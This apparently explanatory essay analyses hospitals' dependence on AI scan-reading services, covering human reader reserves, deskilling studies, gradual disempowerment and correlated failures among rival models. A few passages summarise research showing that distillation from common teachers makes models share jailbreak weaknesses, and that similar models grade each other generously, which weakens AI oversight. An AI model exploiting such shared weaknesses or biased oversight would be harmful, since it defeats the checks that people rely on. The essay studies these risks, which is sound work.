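The table compares what happens when one hospital gives up AI and when all of them do.

| Situation | One hospital gives up AI alone | All 100 give up AI | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers for 20, no rivalry | Loses 0 | Lose 80 | More readers |
| Readers for 100, rivalry | Loses 0.2 | Gain 10 | A binding agreement to stop |
| Readers for 20, rivalry | Loses 0.2 | Lose 70 | More readers, then an agreement |
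| No readers | Loses 1 | Lose 100 | Rebuilding the profession |

An agreement to give up AI is useless when there are too few people to read scans. If all 100 hospitals signed it, 80 would still have nobody to read theirs. They need more readers, or some assurance that the four AI services will not all stop at the same time.

The hospitals may still need to agree on who pays to train the readers. Training enough people to cover one more hospital reduces the loss in a general withdrawal by 1. That benefit is spread over 100 hospitals, so a hospital that paid the full cost of the training would gain only 0.01 unless it could keep the new readers.

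In the competitive trap, extra readers don't help, because there are already enough for everyone and a hospital that used them would still lose patients to faster rivals. It needs confidence that its rivals will stop using AI too. Promises alone are weak, because a hospital that secretly kept its AI while the others gave theirs up would have 1 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.2, compared with 1 if it kept its word.

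Hendrycks and colleagues raise the same difficulty about proposals for a voluntary halt to AI development. Armed forces want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger the halt, and without a way to verify compliance, each country would suspect the others of working in secret and carry on. Hospitals in one country are easier to police because a health ministry could ban the practice, inspect their records and fine those that cheated. No authority has similar power over rival states.

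If the hospitals face both problems at once, they need more human readers before they agree to stop using AI. Their combined total is 90 while they all use AI, so stopping would leave them worse off until there were readers for more than 90 hospitals. In the meantime, a regulator could require every hospital to send a fifth of its scans to human readers. That would keep all the existing readers in work, and no hospital would lose patients to its rivals by complying, because the rivals would have to do the same.

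## How the human alternative disappears

So far we have assumed that human readers could always cover 20 hospitals. In practice, the number would depend on how long the hospitals had relied on AI before it stopped and how long people then had to respond.

### From the first hour to the fifteenth year

In the first hour after all four services stop, only the readers on duty can help. Suppose they can cover 8 hospitals. Within a month, managers have called in everyone else and reopened the old reading rooms, and the readers can cover 20.

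Covering more than 20 hospitals requires training new readers. Suppose training takes five years, each working reader can supervise one trainee at a time, and no one retires. The workforce can then double every five years, so it can cover all 100 hospitals within 15 years. If the hospitals had kept only enough readers for 5 hospitals, recovery would take 25 years.

| Time since all AI stopped | Readers for 20 remained | Readers for 5 remained | No readers remained |
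|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| One month | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 years | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 years | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 15 years | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| 25 years | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Each time the number of readers halves before the stoppage, the recovery takes five years longer. If no readers are left, their number can't double, and the hospitals would have to find teachers abroad or work from old textbooks.

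Any figure for category dependence therefore needs to include the time it applies to. With enough readers for 20, the figure is 92 in the first hour, 80 after a month, 60 after five years and 0 after fifteen years.

### Fewer readers and more scans

The fallback after a month depends on how many readers there are, how many scans each can read properly, and how many scans the hospitals need:

hospitals covered = (readers × scans per reader) ÷ scans per hospital

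The number of people who can read scans falls if nobody replaces those who retire. If a tenth of those remaining leave each year, the number of hospitals they can cover drops from 20 to 12 after five years and 7 after ten. Hospitals might stop hiring juniors because AI can read the simple scans that juniors used to learn on.

Human skills can start to decline before AI is good enough to replace them. Once people expect machines to take over a task, firms and workers have less reason to invest in the human skill, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls "anticipatory disinvestment." If medical students expect AI to read scans in ten years, fewer may choose radiology today, and hospitals would then need AI more.

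Early signs of this appear in hiring. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites two studies that found declines in junior hiring at firms adopting AI. Fewer junior posts now could mean fewer experienced people later, though a firm might train its juniors differently or hire experienced staff from elsewhere.

Readers also need tools. If a hospital has thrown away its paper request forms and cancelled the software that displayed scans without AI, its readers may turn up and be unable to start work. This problem is worst in the first hours and, unlike a shortage of readers, can be fixed fairly quickly with money.

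The human fallback can shrink even if every reader stays and keeps their skills. Cheap AI may lead doctors to order twice as many scans, and the same readers could then cover only 10 hospitals instead of 20. If half the readers had also left and the rest worked 20% more slowly, they could cover only 20 × 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 2 = 4 hospitals. Patients might lose less than this suggests, because some of the extra scans would be less important and the readers would start with the urgent ones.

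Whether humans remain a fallback also depends on the standard people will accept. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports results from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening with 105,934 women. AI support cut the reading workload by 44% compared with standard practice, in which two people read every scan, and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

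Suppose a screening programme also cut its readers by 44% and then lost its AI. The remaining readers could do 56% of the old work, which would cover 56% of the women if two people still had to read each scan. They could cover everyone if the programme accepted one reading per scan, but they would presumably miss more cancers.

### Why another AI provider does not help

A fifth scan service would add no human readers, so the human fallback would stay at 20. It could make it less likely that every service stops at the same time, provided it did not share the others' weaknesses. But if all five stopped, the hospitals would still lose 80.

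A fifth service would give hospitals another supplier, but it could also leave them with fewer people to turn to if all the services failed. If it cut prices, doctors might order more scans, and hospitals might give it some of the work that still keeps human readers in practice.

### Whether experts lose their skill

The most discussed evidence that AI erodes an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detector at the end of 2021. The centres then switched it on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could see how well doctors who regularly used AI performed without it.

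The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Because this is a before-and-after comparison, any other change at the same time could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

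Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, lists this gap among her reasons for caution and thinks other differences between the patients probably remained. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that neither the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced ones fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

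Another reason for doubt is that even on days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before AI arrived. If the only change had been a loss of unassisted skill, the detector would probably have made up for much of it. Different patients or busier clinics could have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that some earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit because they compared AI with unassisted doctors whose performance had already declined from using it.

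A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori (who also worked on the Polish study) and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a detector. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate fell to 36.3% afterwards, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

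The Norwegian study has limitations too. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and the results for the experienced group don't rule out a moderate decline. The study also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI's benefit came mainly from detecting small adenomas, so the Norwegian study could have missed a decline in doctors' ability to spot the smallest polyps.

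Even if AI caused the whole Polish decline, the doctors still found about four fifths as many patients with adenomas as before. The same decline among the scan readers would cut their coverage from 20 hospitals to about 16. Two years of retirements without replacement would cut coverage by as much, and the retirements would continue.

Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose their skills. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated and focused. If so, regular practice without AI might restore their performance in much less time than it takes to train a new doctor.

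### Whether beginners learn the skill at all

The problem could be bigger among beginners, who may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had not used before and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on a later quiz taken without AI, and the others averaged 67%. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

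The way people used the assistant seemed to matter. Shen and Tamkin identified three patterns in which programmers kept thinking for themselves, for example by asking for explanations. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% in these patterns and from 24% to 39% in the other three. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who were already better learners may have asked better questions.

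Programming students show a similar gap between doing a task and learning from it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 0.89 out of 1 on an assignment, while those without it scored 0.69. On a quiz right afterwards, the students with AI scored 0.41 and the others 0.53, and the gap was just as large 48 hours later. In the AI group, 48% could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others.

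Using AI can make people worse at working without it, even in simple arithmetic. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 585 people solved fraction problems. Those with AI did better while they had it, but worse than the control group once it was gone.

Other experiments found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem, and some of them worked on it with AI. On follow-up questions without AI, those who had used it did no worse than the others, and the less educated ones did slightly better. The follow-up came immediately and was about the same problem, so the result is weak evidence about lasting skills. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) mentions a 2024 study by Karny and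 colleagues that found neither a later loss of skill nor any lasting benefit.

Fan's review suggests that the design of the tool explains part of the disagreement. In a trial with about a thousand high school students, access to an ordinary chatbot lowered later math exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers caused no detectable loss. In a separate experiment with 211 people, AI access raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

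Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't justify a claim about whole populations in either direction. Experiments that measure what people can do without AI are small and usually short, and the large records of everyday AI use don't measure this. A hospital has the same problem if it tracks only the quality of its AI-assisted reports, because those could improve for years while its staff became less able to work without AI.

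For the hospitals, the main lesson of the experiments is that a headcount of readers can be misleading. A reader who trained with an AI that supplied the answers might be fully qualified and still struggle without it. The largest gap in Shen and Tamkin's study was on questions about finding errors in code, and a reader would need the equivalent skill even while the AI was running.

### Gradual disempowerment

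Losing the human alternative could reduce people's influence even if AI never stopped working. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and both need human work to run. If AI replaces that work, it removes the second reason and makes deliberate steering harder.

Before AI, the hospitals could read no scans if their readers walked out, so the readers could block a change they thought was unsafe. With AI, the hospitals do equally well with or without the readers, so their dependence on the readers is 0. By Emerson's definition, the readers' power over the hospitals is also 0. This can happen without the four services agreeing on anything or seeking power.

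Kulveit and colleagues expect the same change to spread through the economy under the competitive pressure that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. A state funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to represent its citizens than one funded by taxes on their work. Companies will use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. Humans could permanently lose influence without any sudden takeover.

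One objection is that people have always found new work after past automation. Fan describes education as society's main way of recovering from such changes for two centuries. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, while AI may eventually outperform people at nearly all mental work. The disagreement is partly about how capable AI will become, because if some essential work still required people, those who did it would keep their leverage.

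People can also have influence without working. Pensioners do no paid work, yet they vote, own property and spend money. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich through ownership or government payments, but they expect people's share of economic decisions to shrink. Pensioners also live in countries where other people still work and pay taxes, so their position may not show what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

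Another reply is that losing a skill need not mean losing power. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue, for example, that people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation are not disempowered, because they can still perceive the world accurately and act on their values. But these people would be in trouble if the satellite signals failed. The reply is also only partial, since it concerns individuals in particular situations, and the paper shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*.

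The most useful reply for the hospitals comes from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which argues that handing over work does not permanently disempower people while they keep real decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. It accepts the mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* but denies that permanent disempowerment must follow. Hospitals that have kept enough readers can still reverse the change, and the readers keep some influence if the hospitals take seriously the possibility of losing AI.

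### How far this has gone

Most sectors are still far from losing their human alternative. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American national income at around 60%, where it has stayed for over a century. The measure is crude, because it could hold steady while one profession disappeared, but it suggests that the economy still needs people.

AI use is widespread. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. But many of them could probably manage without it, since the median user surveyed by Brynjolfsson and colleagues wanted little compensation for giving up AI. Fan reports that across more than four million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, people worked with the AI in about 57% of use and handed tasks over to it in 43%. Someone who hands over a task may still be able to do it themselves.

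Some hospitals have given up AI without difficulty. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried an AI colonoscopy detector for three months. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients when they used it and 41.8% when they didn't, which was not a significant difference, and the unit stopped using it. The Norwegian doctors went back to working without AI as part of their trial. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, people still did more than half the usual amount of mammogram reading.

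*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* finds that the only evidence of lost skill in software is industry usage data and workers' own reports. So hospitals with no human readers remain hypothetical in the fields researchers have studied most closely. The researchers' figures describe the recent past, though, and a profession could decline for years before a shortage became obvious.

### Generators, pilots and the cost of a reserve

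Modern hospitals can't work without electricity, so they keep generators as a second source. The equivalent for AI would be a backup model on the hospital's own computers. It would help if the four services went offline, but not if the backup had the same fault as they did or if a regulator banned AI from reading scans.

Autopilots handle most of a typical flight, but airlines have kept a human alternative, since pilots stay on board and regularly practise emergencies in simulators. The pilots are there anyway, so the main extra cost is their training. Human readers would be more expensive to keep if the hospitals had no other use for them.

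Suppose the value of 100 represents a year's scans, and human reading costs 0.1 a year more per hospital than AI. Keeping human readers employed at 20 hospitals then costs an extra 2 a year. If all AI were unavailable for a whole year, those readers would save 20 of that value, so keeping them would be worth the cost if such a stoppage happened at least once every ten years. In a one-month stoppage they would save only about 1.7, so keeping them would not be worth the cost even if one happened every year.

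This calculation probably undervalues the readers. In an emergency they would read the most urgent scans first, and those readings are worth more than average. They could also train others. In the earlier table, starting with readers for 20 hospitals instead of 5 shortens a full recovery by ten years. For short stoppages, overtime and postponed appointments might still be cheaper than a permanent reserve.

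Having doctors work without AI to keep them in practice can also harm patients. In Poland, doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of patients on days without AI and 25.3% on days with it. If AI caused that difference, doctors missed a finding that could have mattered in about 3 of every 100 patients on the days without it. Doctors who read scans could avoid some of this harm by practising on old scans whose correct readings are known, as pilots practise in simulators.

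### Testing the reserve

The hospitals can test their fallback by having readers work without AI for a day and measuring how long the first reading takes, how many scans the readers complete and how many findings they miss. To protect patients, the AI could keep running in the background and alert a supervisor if a reader missed something urgent. A one-day drill would expose missing forms and wrong telephone numbers, but it would not show whether the readers could keep going for a month, when postponed scans could no longer wait.

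All the hospitals also have to do the drill at the same time. If they take turns, each one can borrow readers from the other 99, and all 100 can pass even though there are only enough readers for 20. Concluding that all 100 could manage at once would be the same mistake as concluding that everyone can leave Cohen's locked room together because any one person can.

A drill in all 100 hospitals at once would be disruptive, so they could start by comparing their emergency plans. Each plan should name the readers it relies on and the hours each has promised. If the same reader appears in five plans, the hospitals should count her only once.

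## How shared training and base models make rival systems fail together

The hospitals will need all their human readers at once only if all four scan services stop at the same time, so the number of readers worth keeping depends on how likely that is.

Suppose each service is down on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, meaning that one service's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail, the probability that all four are down on a given day is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000001, or one day in about 270,000 years. A manager who believed that figure could reasonably lay off every reader.

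Now suppose a tenth of each service's failures have a common cause, meaning one event or shared feature that makes several systems fail together. If this cause always takes down all four services, a general stoppage happens on about 0.1% of days, or once every 2.7 years. Each service is as reliable as before, but a general stoppage is 100,000 times as likely.

The hospitals' category dependence is 80 in both cases. The common cause only makes them suffer that loss more often.

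### Counting independent systems

The effective number of independent systems is the number of unrelated systems that would give the same protection as the actual group. If p is the probability that one system fails, then:

effective number = ln P(all fail) ÷ ln p

For the hospitals this is ln 0.001 ÷ ln 0.01 = 1.5, so their four suppliers give them only as much protection as one and a half independent ones would.

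| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that all four fail | Effective number of systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00000001 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.001 | 1.5 |
| Half | 0.005 | 1.15 |
| All | 0.01 | 1 |

Adding more services of the same kind would hardly help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the common cause. Even 100 services that shared it would count as 1.5.

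The effective number can fall even as the hospitals become safer. If each service improved until it was down on only 0.1% of days, and a tenth of those failures still had a common cause, the probability of a general stoppage would drop to 0.0001. The effective number would fall from 1.5 to 1.33, because redundancy would add less to the reliability of a single service.

Nobody could confirm a figure like 0.00000001 by observation, because the hospitals would wait hundreds of thousands of years for one joint failure. Butler and Finelli made this point about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

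### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides each output. The vote protects against a mistake only if most of the teams avoided it.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programmers who work separately make different mistakes. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a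 million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

Individually, 23 of the 27 programs were right in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. But in some cases, as many as eight failed together. Even if every program had failed in 1% of cases, independent failures would produce a case with eight failures in at most one of about 4,500 repetitions of the whole experiment. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, according to a passage the engineer Ganssle quotes on his blog.

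These programs had no common ancestor. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working alone still make mistakes in the same places. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Brilliant, Knight, and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to prevent the faults that made programs fail together.

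Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. The programmers were students, most with only a few months' work experience, so the exact rate of joint failure may not apply to professional teams.

Running two programs can still be useful if a disagreement between them triggers a safe response. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much, leaving the crew to land by backup procedures. Swedish State Railways turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. The hospitals could send a scan to a human reader whenever two services disagreed, though this would not catch a wrong reading that both services gave.

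### What rival models have in common

Knight and Leveson's students shared a specification and some reference books. Developers of AI systems often share much more, including training data, base models, post-training methods and the outputs of one another's models.

Suppose a rare tumour appears in one scan in 10,000, and all four services learn from the same archive of 10,000 scans. The probability that the archive contains no example is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, and in that case all four services may miss the tumour. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, use a case like this to prove that more data can be the only way to make such joint failures rare.

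If each service had its own archive of 10,000 scans, the probability that none of the archives included the tumour would fall to about 2%. One shared archive of 40,000 scans would be just as likely to include the tumour, and if it did, all four services could learn from it. With separate archives, each service would still have a 37% chance of having no example of the tumour. So when the problem is a gap in the data, pooling the data can be better than keeping the services different.

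A shared base model can pass on faults other than gaps in data, because every developer who adapts it starts from the same numerical values. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two of Meta's Llama models, one of which adds image handling to a closely related language model. When both models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

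Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can link products that have different base models. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Other people have trained open models from five developers on outputs attributed to Anthropic's Claude. A model trained this way can also pick up traits of its teacher that are invisible in the training examples.

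Developers also finish training their models in similar ways, such as by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Kim and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 that models trained on human feedback give less varied answers. It is less clear whether this makes different companies' models make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) lists this training as one possible reason for correlated errors, along with overlapping data and similar internal design, but does not test which is responsible.

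### How often models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues analyzed 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models. They also analyzed 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same answer when both were wrong.

On Helm the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Almost every pair on both leaderboards agreed more than chance would predict.

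Kim and colleagues looked for features that predicted this agreement. On Hugging Face, it was 7.6 percentage points higher for models with the same base architecture and 6.6 points higher for models from the same company. On Helm, the company mattered less, at 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models.

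A hospital that replaces one excellent AI service with another from a different company may gain less protection from errors than it expects. Two good models could choose the same wrong answer because the questions they still miss have one especially tempting wrong option, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Mistakes in the answer key would also exaggerate the measured overlap in errors, because two good models could both give the right answer and be marked wrong on the leaderboard.

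On the HELM benchmark, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then used the ratings to simulate 20 firms, each using one of the models to choose a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.75^20, or 0.3%, if the firms had chosen independently. The 20 firms therefore count as ln 0.2 ÷ ln 0.75 = 5.6 independent ones by the formula for the effective number. Some of this overlap does no harm, because 20 competent recruiters should all turn down a hopeless applicant.

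Measuring agreement on all questions, and not only on mistakes, raises a different problem. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on an earlier measure that subtracts the agreement accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

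Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If two models with the same accuracy agreed on 91%, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than unrelated models would. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to each option.

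They found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They also used nine models to judge other models' answers, and all nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. A hospital that used one scan service to audit another could run into the same bias.

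### Forecasts and attacks

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, to estimate probabilities for 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which barely changed after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro compares this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and concludes that the three models behave almost like a single model.

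The correlation is weaker evidence of a shared bias than it looks, because Spiro calculates each error as the forecast minus the outcome, scored as 1 or 0, so any two forecasters' errors have the outcome in common. Suppose half the events happen, and two people who know nothing about the events guess independently, with guesses that average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

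Spiro also examined whether the models' biases had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus and found no clear evidence that they had, though the study was too small to rule it out. Such a spread could also weaken the hospitals' human fallback, because readers who learned from AI could come to share its blind spots and would then be less useful as a check on it.

Other shared weaknesses appear only when someone attacks the systems. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimated how many different attacks it takes to get a harmful answer from every model in a group. A smaller number means the models share more weaknesses. They then compared groups of models before and after training on the outputs of a common teacher model.

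For a group of six models, the average number of attacks fell from 3.3 to 3.1 after training on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 1.7 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. For a more varied group of eight, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.1 and then to 3.8.

The decline could be partly because each model became easier to attack individually. In a test with ten small models, individual resistance to attack fell by 5.3%, but the number of attacks needed to compromise 85% of the group fell by 15%. This suggests the common teacher also made their weaknesses more alike. The attacks relied on access to the models' internal workings, so the numbers may not apply to rival commercial systems whose developers keep those workings secret.

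### Common ancestry or hard questions

Researchers call heavy reliance on the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that how much monoculture researchers find depends on how much agreement they expect from independent models. The three reanalyse data from the study by Kim and colleagues, which Garg also worked on.

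A baseline that allows only for accuracy ignores that some questions are harder than others, so even unrelated systems can fail together more often than it predicts. Suppose half of all scans are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated services each read 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones correctly. Each is right 70% of the time, so the baseline predicts that both will be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of scans. But both will be wrong on 0.25% of the easy scans and 30.25% of the hard ones, an average of about 15%.

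Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. After this adjustment, the excess agreement between models shrank substantially on both leaderboards, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected.

But the researchers had to infer how hard each question was from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, a question that falls in it looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on Helm, the models seemed unrelated, which is implausible for products of one company. Their similarity became visible as the researchers added models from other developers. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

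They leave open whether the Helm models are a monoculture. Even among the wider range of models on Hugging Face, they found clusters that corresponded to model families and contributors, and they conclude that some monoculture exists there. The claim that models with a common origin make similar errors therefore seems better supported than the claim that all leading models do.

When every service misreads a scan, the result for the patient is the same whether the cause was common ancestry or a hard scan. In the example of easy and hard scans, the two unrelated services count as only 1.6 independent ones (ln 0.1525 ÷ ln 0.3). The cause matters when the hospitals choose a remedy. A service with a different base model would help with faults inherited from the old model, but it would probably struggle with the same hard scans. Human readers would help with those scans only if they found different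 ones hard.

### A defence of monoculture

It is not necessarily bad for everyone to use the same algorithm. The best-known argument against it comes from a 2021 model by Kleinberg and Raghavan, described in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). In the model, two firms hire one candidate each, one after the other. Each firm can use its own algorithm or a more accurate one available to both. Each may do better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two people hired can be worse on average than if both firms had used their own. With the shared algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the first firm's list, whereas its own algorithm would have provided a second opinion.

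Hedden and Raghavan nevertheless think that critics have exaggerated the harm. Critics often object that if all employers use the same algorithm, they will all reject the same people. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is the same either way, so just as many people would go without one if employers used different algorithms.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that several independent algorithms together hold more information than a single one of equal quality. But someone could combine them into one algorithm that averages their scores. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, the combined algorithm made the best choices, followed closely by the separate algorithms, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. Hedden and Raghavan admit that building the combined version might be impractical. They also argue that competition limits the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good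 candidates whom the common algorithm overlooks.

The objection they find most persuasive is that people who share all their information may stop experimenting too soon. For example, a good candidate who makes a poor first impression may never get another chance if every recruiter sees the same record. In their simulations, users who shared everything failed to identify the better of two options more often than users split into separate groups.

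The reply that somebody else gets the job when every firm rejects one applicant does not apply to medical scans, because no other patient benefits when every service misses a tumour.

Combining the four services could make readings more accurate. But if one provider sold the combination and the hospitals gave up their separate contracts, their single-system dependence would rise from 0 to 80. They could avoid this by comparing the four readings in-house and continuing with the other three services if one stopped.

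### Wrong together and down together

The AI studies measure whether systems give similar answers or have similar weaknesses, not whether services become unavailable at the same time. Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It does not measure how often both are wrong or how often both go offline, so it should not be used in the calculation for the four scan services. The figure of one tenth for failures with a common cause is invented, and these studies do not provide a measured one to replace it.

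If all four services misread the same one scan in every 1,000, the hospitals lose about 0.1 out of 100, and they may never notice because the services' readings match. If all four go offline, the hospitals lose 80 out of 100 and find out immediately.

An error shared by several AI services can cause them all to stop at the same time. If a fault in a common base model killed a patient, a regulator might suspend every service built on it. The providers might also withdraw their services while they looked for a fix, or after an attack that worked on all of them. Services can also stop together without sharing any errors, for instance if they run in the same data centre and it fails.

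### What different ancestry buys and costs

Suppose the common cause is a base model behind all four services, and one provider moves to an unrelated one. The probability that the other three fail together on a given day is still about 0.001, but the fourth is down on only 1% of those days. The probability that all four fail together therefore falls to 0.00001, or one day in about 270 years. The effective number of systems rises from 1.5 to 2.5. Adding a fifth service that used the old base model would have left it at 1.5.

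Whether the unrelated service is worth using depends on how long the stoppages last. If a year's scans are again valued at 100, the hospitals would lose an average of 0.08 a year to one-day stoppages with a probability of 0.001, and the unrelated service would prevent nearly all of that loss. But if 25 hospitals used that service every day and it misread one more scan in 100 than the others did, they would lose 0.25 a year to the extra errors. If stoppages are short, the hospitals would do better to stay with the most accurate services.

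If the common base model has a 1% chance each year of being unavailable for the whole year, the expected loss is 0.8 a year, and an unrelated service would again prevent almost all of it. The hospitals could keep the unrelated service on standby to avoid the extra errors in ordinary times, but they would have to pay for enough capacity for it to take over at short notice.

An unrelated AI service would save 80 in a year-long stoppage, while the human readers would save only 20. But if a regulator banned AI from reading scans, only the human readers would help.

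Accuracy can matter more than diversity in ordinary use. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, firms did best when they used the latest model from each company. Those models made more similar errors than randomly selected models did, but they were also more accurate.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N independent versions of a program cost about N times as much as one, though language models have made programs much cheaper to write. But versions written by the same model may share the same mistakes.

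Training AI systems on separate data has a similar drawback. If each of four services has a 10% chance of failing to learn how to read a particular kind of scan, and their training data are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.1^4 = 0.0001. But together they need four times as much data. Cohen and colleagues show that training several times on the same data can sometimes be a substitute that needs less data. This helps when a mistake depends on chance events during training, such as a model's random starting values, but not when the data lack the necessary example.

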